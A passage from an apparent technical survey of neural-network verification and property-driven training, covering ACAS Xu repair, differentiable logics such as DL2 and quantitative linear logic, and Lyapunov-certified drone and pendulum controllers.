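ART, short for abstraction refinement-guided training, applies certified training to these large regions. It divides each region into boxes, propagates bounds through the network for every box, and adds a loss term that measures how far the bounds fall short of the specification. When this term reaches zero on all the boxes, the bounds prove that the network meets the specification throughout the regions. During training, ART splits the boxes that contribute most to the loss into smaller ones.

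Splitting the region reduces the pressure on the network to become flat. Intervals can prove that the original two-neuron network meets its specification once the region is split in half, so a method that trains on the two halves would leave the weights unchanged, whereas one that trains on the whole region would change them.

Leino and colleagues report that all 45 networks ART produced were proved safe, compared with only nine of the originals. However, the new networks agreed with the originals on only about 94% of 5,000 random inputs per network. Agreement was just as low for the nine networks that had been safe from the start, so the changes came from the training method rather than from correcting violations.

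Nothing guarantees that the added term will reach zero. On a different task, predicting whether two vehicles will collide, the original network met 328 of 500 local robustness specifications. ART raised this to 481, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.8%.

### Correcting the output at run time

Leino and colleagues leave the weights alone and add a layer that corrects the scores whenever they violate a property. For each input, the layer does the following:

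1. It checks which properties apply to the input.
2. If the scores satisfy all of these properties, it passes them on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a set of comparisons, such as "weak right scores below clear of conflict", that would satisfy the properties without contradicting each other. It first tries those that keep the network's preferred advisory on top.
4. It rearranges the existing scores to fit those comparisons.

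Their version reverses the scores so that the system advises the option with the highest score, and property 2 then forbids clear of conflict from having the lowest. Suppose the network gives clear of conflict 100, weak left 900, weak right 300, strong left 140 and strong right 500. The layer can rearrange these scores into 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500. Clear of conflict no longer has the lowest score, and the system still advises weak left.

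The guarantee holds for any weights and requires no verification of the network. If some order of the scores satisfies every property that applies, the output satisfies them too. If no order does, the layer gives no advisory, but this never happens for ACAS Xu. Leino and colleagues also proved that the layer keeps the network's original advisory whenever the properties allow it. The method covers all ten properties except property 1, which limits a score's value rather than its position in the order.

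The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input on a graphics processor, making each prediction up to eight times slower. The delay does not depend on the size of the network and was still under a millisecond on an image classifier with about 24 million parameters.

On the test inputs, the corrected networks always gave the same advice as the originals. None of those inputs included a violation that required different advice, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. When such a violation occurs, the layer can only ensure that the new advisory is allowed. If a network advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder straight ahead, property 3 allows any of the four turns, including one in the wrong direction. The layer also corrects nothing outside the region, so the same mistake at a distance of 1,801 feet would remain uncorrected.

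| Route | Guarantee | Main risk | Agreement with the original | Delay in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair loop, early-exit verifier | proof of the finished network | may not end | 99.5% (median) | none |
| ART | proof once the bound term is zero | may not reach zero | about 94% (mean) | none |
| Self-correcting layer | holds for any weights | allowed advice may still be wrong | 100% | 0.26 ms |

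The agreement figures come from different samples, and the loop's task was easier because it repaired only property 2. ART handled every property that applied to each network, and the self-correcting layer handled all of them except property 1. The layer is the obvious choice if the aircraft's computer can run it and the properties concern only the order of the scores. A developer who needs a plain network with no extra code must choose between the loop, which changes less, and ART, which has handled more properties at once.

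A Safety Net is a different kind of run-time correction, which stores some of the lookup table's entries in boxes alongside the network. If an input falls inside a box, the system returns the stored entry; otherwise it uses the network. The replacement advice therefore matches the table, rather than only satisfying a property, but the stored entries take extra memory. In an earlier study of horizontal manoeuvres in ACAS Xu, they took relatively little memory compared with the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) applies the method to open-source networks for both horizontal and vertical manoeuvres, and uses it in a certification argument for AS6983, a forthcoming standard for machine learning in aviation.

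## A drone controller trained from a logical formula

The repairs of ACAS Xu corrected failures in networks that were already trained. A developer can also include the specification in the loss from the start of training. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) did this for a gliding drone in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*. They chose the drone partly because the training data for ACAS Xu is not public.

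The drone imitates the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber, which glide stably over long distances. It steers by shifting its centre of mass, and it should descend along the line y = −x, losing one metre of height for every metre it travels forward. The controller is a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU neurons. Its six inputs are two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the drone's horizontal and vertical position. Its single output, f, sets the position of the centre of mass between 0.181 and 0.193, and higher values pitch the drone down.

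Flinkow and colleagues wrote four properties:

1. If the drone is at least 2 metres above the line, then f ≥ 0.187, so that it pitches down.
2. If it is within 2 metres of the line and at a suitable pitch angle, then 0.184 ≤ f ≤ 0.19.
3. If it is at most 2 metres above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, then f ≤ 0.187, so that it pitches up.
4. Near the line, the difference between the outputs for two states is at most 0.3 times the distance between the states.

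### Training inside a box

For each training example, the loss has two parts:

λ · (prediction error) + (1 − λ) · (largest logical loss found in the box).

The logical loss measures how badly an output violates the property. For property 1, it can be max(0.187 − f, 0), which is zero when the property holds. An automatic method adjusts the balance λ during training.

The "if" part of each property defines the box, with separate lower and upper limits for each input instead of a single ε. For property 2, the pitch angle must lie between −0.786 and −0.747 radians, while both velocities can take any value in their normal range. A version of PGD adapted to these boxes searches for the state with the largest logical loss, taking 50 steps from each of 80 random starts. The weight update is the same as in adversarial training.

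A box can only limit each variable separately, so it can't express a condition such as "two metres above the line", which relates height to horizontal position. Flinkow and colleagues therefore take the horizontal position from the training example. For an example at x = 10, the condition becomes y ≥ −8. But the formula as printed doesn't fix the horizontal position of the state being searched, so the box also contains the point x = 1, y = −8, which is seven metres below the line. Unless the code fixes that position too, the controller will be trained to pitch the drone down in places where it should not.

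Another problem with the printed version of property 3 is that it defines "moving fast" as a velocity of at most −0.3, but the stated range for that velocity is 0.97 to 3.49. This is presumably a misprint. Taken literally, the property would cover no states, so a verifier would prove it for any network.

The table gives the results on test data. The error is the root mean squared difference from the target output, as a share of the output's range. The last two columns show how often the property held at random points in the boxes and at points chosen by the attack. DL2 and fuzzy logic are two ways to turn a formula into a loss.

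| Property | Training | Error | Held at random points | Held under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 3.0% | 96.9% | 34.4% |
| 1 | DL2 | 5.5% | 100% | 98.4% |
| 1 | Fuzzy | 5.7% | 100% | 98.4% |
| 2 | Ordinary | 3.0% | 23.4% | 0% |
| 2 | DL2 | 8.6% | 100% | 95.3% |
| 2 | Fuzzy (best of four) | 9.4% | 100% | 85.9% |
| 3 | Ordinary | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | DL2 | 10.2% | 100% | 95.3% |
| 3 | Fuzzy | 9.7% | 100% | 92.2% |
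| 4 | Ordinary | 3.0% | 57.8% | 0% |
| 4 | DL2 | 15.4% | 100% | 71.9% |
| 4 | Fuzzy | 18.0% | 100% | 93.8% |

Training on the formula made a large difference, but the error at least doubled for property 2 and rose five- or sixfold for property 4. The effect on flight is hard to judge, because the error measures distance from the target outputs, not how well the drone follows the line. The percentages for the properties are all multiples of 1/64, so the test sample was probably small, with each test point worth about 1.6 percentage points.

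None of these figures proves that a trained controller meets its specification. Flinkow and colleagues report no verifier results for the controllers, and they acknowledge that training on a logical loss gives almost no formal guarantees.

The drone is also an easy test for the logics, because properties 1, 3 and 4 each require a single comparison, with no "and" or "or" to translate. Property 2 has an "and", and it is the only property for which the four fuzzy logics give different results.

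### Turning a formula into a number

A differentiable logic is a set of rules that translates each part of a formula into arithmetic. Fischer and colleagues introduced DL2 for neural networks in 2019. Fuzzy logics, which are much older, replace "true" and "false" with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Signal temporal logic (STL) was designed for statements about signals that change over time. The version used here is one Varnai and Dimarogonas adapted for gradient descent in 2020.

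| Formula | DL2 | Gödel fuzzy logic | Product fuzzy logic | STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True means | 0 | 1 | 1 | above 0 |
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) | difference scaled to 0–1 | difference scaled to 0–1 | b − a |
| A and B | A + B | min(A, B) | A × B | weighted average near the minimum |
| A or B | A × B | max(A, B) | A + B − A × B | weighted average near the maximum |
| A implies B | rewritten as "not A, or B" | 1 if A ≤ B, otherwise B | 1 if A ≤ B, otherwise B/A | not provided |

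Larger values mean a worse violation in DL2 but a greater degree of truth in the other three, so training has to reverse the sign of those three. The main "if … then" of a drone property needs no translation, because the search box contains only inputs that satisfy the "if" part.

Consider the formula

(y₁ ≤ 1) and (y₂ ≤ 0 or y₃ ≤ 0)

for a network whose outputs are y = (1.2, 0.5, 0.1). All three comparisons fail, by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. DL2 gives

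0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

The derivative of the loss is 1 with respect to y₁, 0.1 with respect to y₂ and 0.5 with respect to y₃. Gradient descent therefore lowers all three outputs, and lowers y₃ faster than y₂ because y₃ is closer to satisfying its condition.

We can also apply minimum and maximum to the same three violations. "Or" takes the smaller violation, 0.1, and "and" takes the larger of 0.2 and 0.1, so the loss is 0.2 and depends only on y₁. This loss is the margin from the first section with its sign reversed, so it correctly measures whether the formula holds. But it is a poor training signal, because its gradient with respect to y₂ and y₃ is zero until y₁ has fallen to 1.1.

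### What a translation can lose

Researchers call an "and" shadow-lifting if improving either part always improves the result, so gradient descent can work on both parts. The minimum is not shadow-lifting, because improving the larger part does not change it. Some fuzzy logics are worse. The Łukasiewicz "and" is max(A + B − 1, 0), so if the two parts have truth values of 0.4 and 0.5, the result is 0 and small improvements in either do not change it. The gradient is therefore zero when both parts are far from true and most need improving.

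Scaling comparisons to between 0 and 1 can also remove the gradient. For example, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) scales the violation of a ≤ b by dividing a − b by the absolute value of a + b. When b is zero and a is positive, this fraction is 1, so y₂ ≤ 0 has a truth value of 0 whether y₂ is 0.5 or 0.001. In the worked formula, both sides of the "or" are then completely false, and every fuzzy logic gives 0 with no gradient.

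Other translations keep the gradient but break laws that people rely on when they write formulas. In ordinary logic, "A and A" means the same as A, a property called idempotence, but in DL2 it has twice the loss of A. Writing y₁ ≤ 1 twice in the worked formula raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.45, so an accidental repetition gives that constraint more weight in training.

STL is idempotent, but the value of its "and" depends on how the parts are grouped. Take three conditions violated by 1, 1 and 0.5, with STL's sharpness setting at 1. Combining the first two and then combining the result with the third gives a violation of 0.85. Combining the last two first gives 0.94. A program that rearranged the brackets, which ordinary logic allows, would change the loss.

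Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no "and" on the real numbers can be idempotent, associative (independent of grouping) and shadow-lifting at once. A short argument shows why. Write A ∗ B for "A and B". If ∗ is associative and idempotent, then

A ∗ (A ∗ B) = (A ∗ A) ∗ B = A ∗ B.

Replacing B with A ∗ B therefore leaves the result unchanged. If the result always increases with its second part, A ∗ B must equal B. But then A has no effect, so the result cannot increase with A.

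Every logic has to give up at least one of the three:

| "And" in | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel logic | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz logic | no | yes | no |
| Product logic | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| STL | yes | no | yes |

Affeldt and colleagues used Rocq, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if it can check every step, to verify which laws each logic satisfies. They defined one common language for all the logics and used types to rule out meaningless formulas. For example, DL2 has no "not" for compound formulas, so Rocq rejects any DL2 formula that negates one. They found mistakes in earlier papers, including one of their own. Some of their scaled comparisons were wrong, and the original argument that STL is shadow-lifting left out cases.

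They also gave DL2 its first formal proof rules and proved them sound. They conclude that product logic and DL2 are the most promising candidates for combining good algebraic laws, useful gradients and proof rules. The comparison is mathematical and does not test whether networks trained with these logics are easier to verify.

### Quantitative linear logic

Quantitative linear logic, introduced in 2026, is designed to keep as many of the laws of logic as possible without losing the gradient. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) presents it for training, and *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) develops its theory. It builds on linear logic, from the 1980s, in which using an assumption twice is different from using it once. This suits losses, since adding the same loss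 twice gives a different total from adding it once.

In quantitative linear logic (QLL), lower numbers are truer and a ≤ b becomes simply a − b. "Not A" is −A, and "A implies B" is B − A. The connectives used for training are smooth versions of maximum and minimum:

A and B = (1/p) · ln(e^(pA) + e^(pB)),

A or B = −(1/p) · ln(e^(−pA) + e^(−pB)).

The number p controls how sharp they are. As p grows, they approach the exact maximum and minimum.

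For the worked formula with p = 5, the "or" evaluates to 0.075 and the whole formula to 0.286. The loss changes at rates of 0.65, 0.04 and 0.31 with respect to y₁, y₂ and y₃. Training therefore mostly reduces the worst violation, as it would with the minimum and maximum, but it still adjusts the other two outputs.

QLL's "and" is associative and shadow-lifting, so it cannot be idempotent. But repeating a condition adds only (ln 2)/p, which is about 0.14 for p = 5 and shrinks towards zero as p grows.

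Capucci and colleagues also give the loss a logical meaning. In their system, a proof has a numerical strength instead of just being valid or invalid, and each rule specifies how to combine the strengths of its premises. They prove that, for any one input, e^(−loss) equals the greatest strength a proof of the formula can have. A lower loss therefore corresponds to a stronger proof, whatever the value of p.

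They contrast this with an older theorem about DL2, which says that the loss is zero if and only if the formula holds. They consider the older theorem of little use because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. This criticism is too harsh for a single input, where DL2 gives exactly zero whenever the formula holds. It is fairer for an average over a whole dataset, which rarely reaches zero, because the theorem does not explain nonzero values.

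### One specification for training and proof

A good logic doesn't help if the training loss and the verifier's query come from different properties. Cordeiro and colleagues report such mismatches even for simple robustness. For example, a developer might train a digit classifier so that no score moves by more than 0.05, then use a verifier to check whether the label can change. If the top two scores are less than 0.1 apart, the label can change even though the network satisfies the property it was trained for.

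Vehicle is a programming language designed to prevent this. The user writes and type-checks a specification once, and the compiler translates it for three purposes:

- a loss function for training, using a differentiable logic
- queries for a verifier such as Marabou, a successor to Reluplex
- a statement for an interactive theorem prover, where engineers can use it in a proof about the larger system

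A robustness specification in Vehicle declares the network, the image size, the radius ε and the dataset, then states the property in a few lines. The same property takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard input format for verifiers, because the format must list every pixel. The differentiable logic is also defined in the program. QLL takes about twenty lines, and a user can replace it without changing the specification.

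Vehicle also addresses what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. Engineers think in metres and seconds, while a network usually receives rescaled numbers. Vehicle lets engineers write the property in the original units and include the conversion in the specification. Some of the gap remains, for example when an input means "yes" or "no", coded as 1 and 0. Verifiers usually check every value in between as well, because treating the two cases separately makes verification much slower, so they may return a meaningless counterexample such as 0.97.

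In the drone study, Flinkow and colleagues trained with their own software library and did not use Vehicle. They noted that Vehicle's method for producing such losses was still unfinished. In the 2026 experiments, they again trained with their own library but used Vehicle to pass the properties to Marabou.

### Does a low loss mean that the property holds?

A DL2 loss of zero at a single input means that the formula holds there. In QLL, a loss of zero or less is equivalent to the formula being true only when p is infinite. With p = 5, two conditions that each fail by 0.1, joined by "or", give a loss of −0.04, although the formula is false. This error cannot occur in a formula built only from comparisons and "and", because the smooth maximum is never below the exact one. Formulas with "or" have to be checked again with the exact minimum and maximum.

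Going from one input to the whole box is harder, and PGD may miss the largest loss there. Capucci and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this step because it applies to one input at a time. They leave statements about every point in a continuous region to future work.

The choice of logic also affects the attack, because PGD follows the gradient of the same logical loss. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1 and the search starts at an input where y = 0.8. The DL2 loss is zero there and at all nearby inputs, so the gradient is zero and the search does not move. The QLL loss is −0.2, and its gradient points towards larger values of y. A DL2 attack can therefore miss a violation close to its starting point, making the network appear safe.

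Flinkow and colleagues measured how much this matters in the 2026 experiments. They trained small image classifiers with each logic, attacked them, and gave Marabou 30 seconds to settle each property it was asked about. The table covers three of their properties:

- Threshold: the correct digit's score stays above 0.7.
- Clothing: an item of clothing always scores higher as its own class than as any kind of footwear, and the reverse for footwear.
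- Dice: for each pair of opposite faces on a die, the network reports exactly one as visible.

STL and QLL both have their sharpness set to 5, and every figure is an average over five training runs.

| Property | Logic | No violation found, own loss | No violation found, QLL loss | Proved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | DL2 | 100% | 62.7% | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| Threshold | STL | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 6.6% |
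| Threshold | QLL | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Clothing | DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Clothing | STL | 99.8% | 56.2% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Clothing | QLL | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| Dice | DL2 | 90.0% | 34.1% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| Dice | Gödel | 85.8% | 24.5% | 2.9% | 10.3% |
| Dice | STL | 41.8% | 44.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Dice | QLL | 51.5% | 49.7% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

The first row shows most clearly why a low loss should not be trusted. Attacks with the DL2 loss found no violation for any image, yet the verifier refuted the property for nearly half of the images it checked. Attacks with QLL's loss gave much worse results for the same networks. The threshold property is a single comparison, so how the logics translate "and" and "or" cannot explain the difference. DL2 differs from the other two only in cutting the loss off at zero.

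The gap between the attack and verifier results was even larger for ordinary robustness on digits at ε = 0.2. After training with Gödel logic, the attack failed on 94.7% of the images, but the verifier proved none of them robust and left only 0.4% unsettled. After training with product logic it again proved none robust, and with DL2 it proved an average of 10.4%. Affeldt and colleagues favoured product logic and DL2 for their mathematical properties. With QLL, the verifier proved 46.0% robust and left another 30.0% unsettled.

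QLL's loss does not make attacks reliable either. An attack with that loss found violations for about half of the dice images, but the verifier refuted the property for about 79%.

QLL did not outperform the other logics as consistently as Flinkow and colleagues say. It tied with STL on the threshold property. On an easier dice property, which only forbids reporting both of two opposite faces, the best settings of STL and QLL were almost equal, at 82.4% and 82.9% proved. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points on the 46.0% for digits. All the logics used the same training settings, with no separate tuning, and tuning considerably changed the comparison of certified training methods. QLL's advantage on the clothing property is large enough to be convincing, unlike the smaller differences.

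It is also unclear why QLL does better. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound linking the loss on test data to the share of properties that a verifier will prove. Such a bound would be valuable, since verifying the networks took almost nine days of computing and training them took less than four. Training on interval bounds provides one. Cordeiro and colleagues call differentiable logic the weakest form of property training because of its weaker guarantees, but they add that the stronger methods can handle only a limited range of specifications. In the drone study, Flinkow and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches.

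The drone results need the same caution as the first row of the table. DL2's 98.4% for property 1 means that attacks found no violation in nearly all the boxes, but these attacks may have been as weak as the ones on digits. A verifier could probably determine whether the property holds, because the controller has only 96 hidden neurons and properties 1 to 3 each limit a single output. Reluplex handled aircraft networks with 300 hidden neurons in 2017. Verifiers that accept linear conditions on the inputs could also check the original requirement about height above the line, which the boxes could not express. Property 4 is harder to verify because it involves the straight-line distance between two states, which is not linear. Even if all four properties were proved, the drone could drift away from the line, because each proof covers one output at a time and not the combined effect of a sequence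 of outputs. Ruling out drift requires a model of how the drone moves and a stability condition that holds along its whole path.

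## Controllers trained together with a proof of stability

A controller's small errors can add up over many steps because each action changes the state it receives next. Engineers have long handled this with a method that the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. The method turns a question about infinitely many steps into a condition on a single step, which a neural network verifier can check.

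### A quantity that falls at every step

A system's state x contains the quantities needed to predict its next movement, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The controller outputs u(x), and the dynamics f give the next state, x′ = f(x, u(x)). The controller should bring the system to an equilibrium, such as the pendulum's upright position, and keep it there.

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, much like an energy. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and at every step it must satisfy

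V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x),

where κ is a small positive constant. With κ = 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value per step. It therefore shrinks towards zero, and the state approaches the equilibrium.

This condition rarely holds everywhere. A pendulum with a weak motor may already be falling too fast to catch. The states from which the system does settle form its region of attraction, and a proof has to identify at least part of that region. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, chose a box B around the equilibrium and a threshold ρ, and asked a verifier to prove that, for every x in B,

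either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) and x′ is in B.

The certified region consists of the states in B where V is below ρ. From any of these states, the next state is still in B and V is no higher, so it is also in the certified region. The same argument applies to every later step, so the verifier does not have to compute whole trajectories.

Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box B, then certified the largest region of the form V < c that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues give an example in which every state moves a tenth of the way to the centre of a square at each step, and V is the squared distance from the centre. Their condition certifies the whole square, while the older method certifies only the largest circle inside it, about 79% of the area. The older condition can also be impossible to meet, because a large box can include states from which V does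 not fall. When Yang and colleagues used that condition to train a controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, PGD could always find a violation.

### Why the boxes shrink near the equilibrium

Suppose a controller reduces a system's single state variable, x, by 30% at each step, so x′ = 0.7x. If V = x² and we ignore κ, each step lowers V from x² to 0.49x². The decrease is 0.51x², which is positive for every x except zero.

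Interval bounds do not prove this directly. For x between 0.5 and 1, x² is at least 0.25 and 0.49x² is at most 0.49, so the bound on the fall is

0.25 − 0.49 = −0.24,

although the true fall is never below 0.1275. The bound combines the smallest x² with the largest 0.49x², which occur at different values of x. Cutting the range at 0.7 and 0.9 is enough to prove the fall:

| Range of x | Lower bound on the fall in V |
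|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.25 − 0.2401 = 0.0099 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.49 − 0.3969 = 0.0931 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32 |

Intervals can prove the fall on a piece from a to b only if b is less than a/0.7, or about 1.43a, so the pieces must shrink in proportion to their distance from zero. Covering the range from 0.001 to 1 takes 20 pieces, and covering the range from a millionth to 1 takes 39. No finite number of pieces can extend the proof to zero, because the interval bound on a piece from 0 to b is −0.49b², which is negative for every positive b. CROWN's linear bounds improve this to −0.06b², which is still negative.

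In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this problem. The first lets V(x′) exceed its limit by a small tolerance, up to 10⁻⁶ in their example code. With that tolerance, a single piece from 0 to 0.0014 passes in the example above. The conclusion is slightly weaker, because with κ = 0.1 the proof guarantees only that V eventually settles at or below 10⁻⁵. The second, which they describe for continuous-time systems, leaves out a small region around the equilibrium. The verifier proves that every trajectory enters this region and stays there, but proves nothing about how it behaves inside.

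Yang and colleagues changed the verifier's splitting rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium, where the bounds have to be tightest. Such cuts can be enough if V is built from absolute values. With V = |x|, V falls by x − 0.7x on a piece from 0 to b. Linear bounds give exactly 0.3x, which is never negative there, so the piece passes without further cuts.

### Searching during training, proving afterwards

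Yang and colleagues trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together. They built some of the requirements into the formulas. For example, one of their two forms for V is

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x\*)| + a weighted sum of absolute distances from x\*,

where φ is a network and x\* is the equilibrium. Whatever weights φ has, V is zero at x\* and positive elsewhere. The other form is a quadratic function with the same property. Training and proof therefore only have to deal with the fall in V and with staying inside B.

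Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run PGD on the surface of B to find where V is lowest, and set ρ in proportion to that value.
2. Run PGD from many random states in B to find states that violate the condition.
3. Add these states to the training set.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the violations on the training set.

A further term in the loss lowers V at selected states that the certified region should include. Without it, training could meet the condition by making V larger than ρ almost everywhere, which would leave almost no certified region. Another term penalises large weights, which makes the later proof easier.

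Training uses the same counterexample loop as the aircraft repairs, but without calling a verifier. Earlier methods for training Lyapunov functions called a slow exact solver in each round. Here α,β-CROWN runs only after training, when it also searches for the largest ρ it can prove.

Yang and colleagues also trained controllers that cannot measure the whole state. A second network, called an observer, estimates the state from the sensor readings. The verifier has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of inputs. One of their quadrotors has four state variables and measures distances with a laser scanner (lidar), so its proof covers an eight-dimensional region. Yang and colleagues describe these as the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers with observers.

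The networks are tiny, with two hidden layers of eight neurons each in the quadrotor controllers. Even so, the proof took 33 seconds for a pendulum with two state variables, 1.1 hours for a quadrotor with six, and 8.9 hours for the lidar quadrotor.

Yang and colleagues also found a mistake that shows how a verifier can prove the wrong statement. Another group's program for a vertical take-off aircraft should have skipped only a tiny box around the equilibrium, where all six coordinates are below 0.1 in absolute value. The code took a minimum instead of a maximum, so it skipped every state with any coordinate below that limit, which is nearly half of the region by volume. After the group corrected the program, their training no longer succeeded on the aircraft.

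### Training on the bounds as well

Yang and colleagues trained their controllers on violations until PGD found no more, but the proofs for the quadrotors still took hours. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, explain that this training improves the network at individual states, whereas a verifier works with bounds over whole boxes of states. Once the search finds no violations, that part of the loss does nothing to tighten the bounds.

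In the one-variable example with x′ = 0.7x, no state violates the condition, so training on violations would not change the controller. The interval bound on the range from 0.5 to 1 is still −0.24, and training on that bound would strengthen the controller until x′ = 0.5x, where the bound reaches 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Covering the range from 0.001 to 1 would then take 10 pieces instead of 20. With more state variables the reduction is larger, because each piece can be longer in every direction.

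Bounds over the whole of B are far too loose to train on, so Shi and colleagues also split the region during training. Their method, CT-BaB, has four steps:

1. Cut B into a grid of boxes, usually tens of thousands.
2. For each box, compute the largest violation that the bounds allow, and adjust the controller and V to reduce it.
3. After each pass through the boxes, halve every box that is still unproved. Try the cut along each dimension and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.
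4. After training, give the final boxes to α,β-CROWN as the starting point for the proof.

ART split the input regions of aircraft networks in a similar way, but CT-BaB also reuses the pieces in the final proof. In both methods, splitting reduces how much training has to change the network. In the example, cutting at 0.7 and 0.9 brings the loss to zero without changing the controller.

The loss also includes a small PGD term, which removes most violations early, and a term that keeps the certified region large. The second term applies whenever the share of random states with V below ρ drops under a target. This target was the only setting Shi and colleagues tuned separately for each system.

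For the quadrotor with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during training. By the end, bounds alone proved 95.6% of them, and α,β-CROWN settled the rest after examining another 154 million pieces.

The table compares the two methods. "Reusing boxes" means the proof starts from the boxes left by training. Each region size is a volume in the units of that system's state variables, so sizes cannot be compared between rows.

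| System | Inputs | Proof, Yang | Region, Yang | Proof, CT-BaB | Proof, CT-BaB reusing boxes | Region, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 25 s | 187 | 12.0 s | 2.2 s | 458 |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 6.26 | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 144 s | 49 s | 54.4 |
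| Quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the six-variable quadrotor, training on bounds accounts for most of the speedup. The proof took 144 seconds even without the boxes, compared with 1.1 hours for Yang and colleagues' controller. For the lidar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN did not finish within 12 hours unless it reused the boxes. CT-BaB also succeeded on the vertical take-off aircraft, where the proof took 16 seconds.

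The larger regions are a real improvement, although comparing volumes in many dimensions can exaggerate it. For the lidar quadrotor, a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each of the eight dimensions, and it fills only about 0.1% of B. For the six-variable quadrotor, the published settings give CT-BaB a box twice as wide in tilt angle, so some of the 16-fold increase may come from the larger box.

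CT-BaB moves much of the computation from the proof into training. Training a controller for the six-variable quadrotor took an hour and a half, compared with eight minutes for Yang and colleagues' method, so CT-BaB took longer in total, at 1.5 hours compared with 1.2. On the lidar quadrotor, CT-BaB took less time in total, at 2.8 hours compared with 9.0. Li and colleagues' tutorial, which shares two authors with the CT-BaB paper, says that a quadrotor trained this way is five times faster to verify, but does not give the setting.

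### Disturbances and moving targets

Both methods assume that the dynamics are known exactly. The proofs concern mathematical models that move in steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds, with no wind. Li and colleagues give a version of the condition that allows for disturbances, in which a disturbance w can raise V by some amount ψ(w):

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) + ψ(w).

If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, the state cannot leave the certified region, though it may no longer settle at the equilibrium. For x′ = 0.7x + w and V = x², the condition holds with κ = 0.3 and ψ(w) = w²/0.3. With ρ = 1, the state therefore stays in the region where V is below 1 for any disturbance of size up to 0.3. This limit is exact, because a state close to 1 moves to about 0.7, and a disturbance larger than 0.3 could take it past 1.

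A Lyapunov function of this kind also requires a fixed target, but a drone following a route has a moving target. One alternative is to prove that the system is contracting, which means that any two trajectories get closer at a guaranteed rate, under a suitable measure of distance. The system x′ = 0.7x is contracting because any two states get 30% closer at each step. If the controlled system can follow the planned route, every other trajectory in the region converges to that route.

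Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis*, trained a controller together with its measure of distance, using bound propagation to guarantee contraction. The usual condition concerns a matrix whose entries depend on one another, and bounding it directly ignores these dependencies, which makes the bounds loose. The method instead bounds a different matrix function and checks the corners of the box that encloses its possible values. This takes 2ⁿ checks for n state variables, which run in parallel on a graphics processor. If every check passes, contraction is proved over an entire box of states without dividing it into smaller boxes. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, which needs 1,024 checks, training took less than ten minutes after compilation.

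### Staying safe without settling

Some systems only have to avoid danger. A car must keep clear of obstacles, but it does not have to come to rest. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, trained networks to certify this weaker property for a fixed controller. Let h(x) be positive when a state breaks a safety rule. Ideally, V(x) would be the largest value that h ever takes on the path from x, so that V(x) ≤ 0 would mean that the system never breaks the rule. A trained network only approximates this function, so a verifier has to prove two conditions for every state with V(x) ≤ 0:

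h(x) ≤ 0, and V(x′) ≤ 0.

The first means that no state in the certified region breaks the rule, and the second means that the system cannot leave the region. V does not have to decrease.

Training first fits the network to the equation V(x) = max(h(x), V(x′)), slightly altered so that the fitting converges. The network then goes through the usual counterexample loop, in which a gradient search finds violations in large batches. When the search has found none for a set number of rounds, an exact solver takes over. The solver uses mixed-integer linear programming, with a 0-or-1 variable for the state of each unstable neuron. The method produced a proof for all nine tasks of a new benchmark, Cersyve-9.

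Removing violations tends to shrink the certified region. When V(x) ≤ 0 but V(x′) > 0, training reduces the difference V(x′) − V(x). It can do so by raising V(x) above zero, which removes x from the region. In some experiments, the region disappeared. Yang, Hu and colleagues counteract this by looking for states that obey the rule now and enter the region at the next step. These states are also safe, so training lowers V there to add them to the region.

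#### Mapping where the violations are

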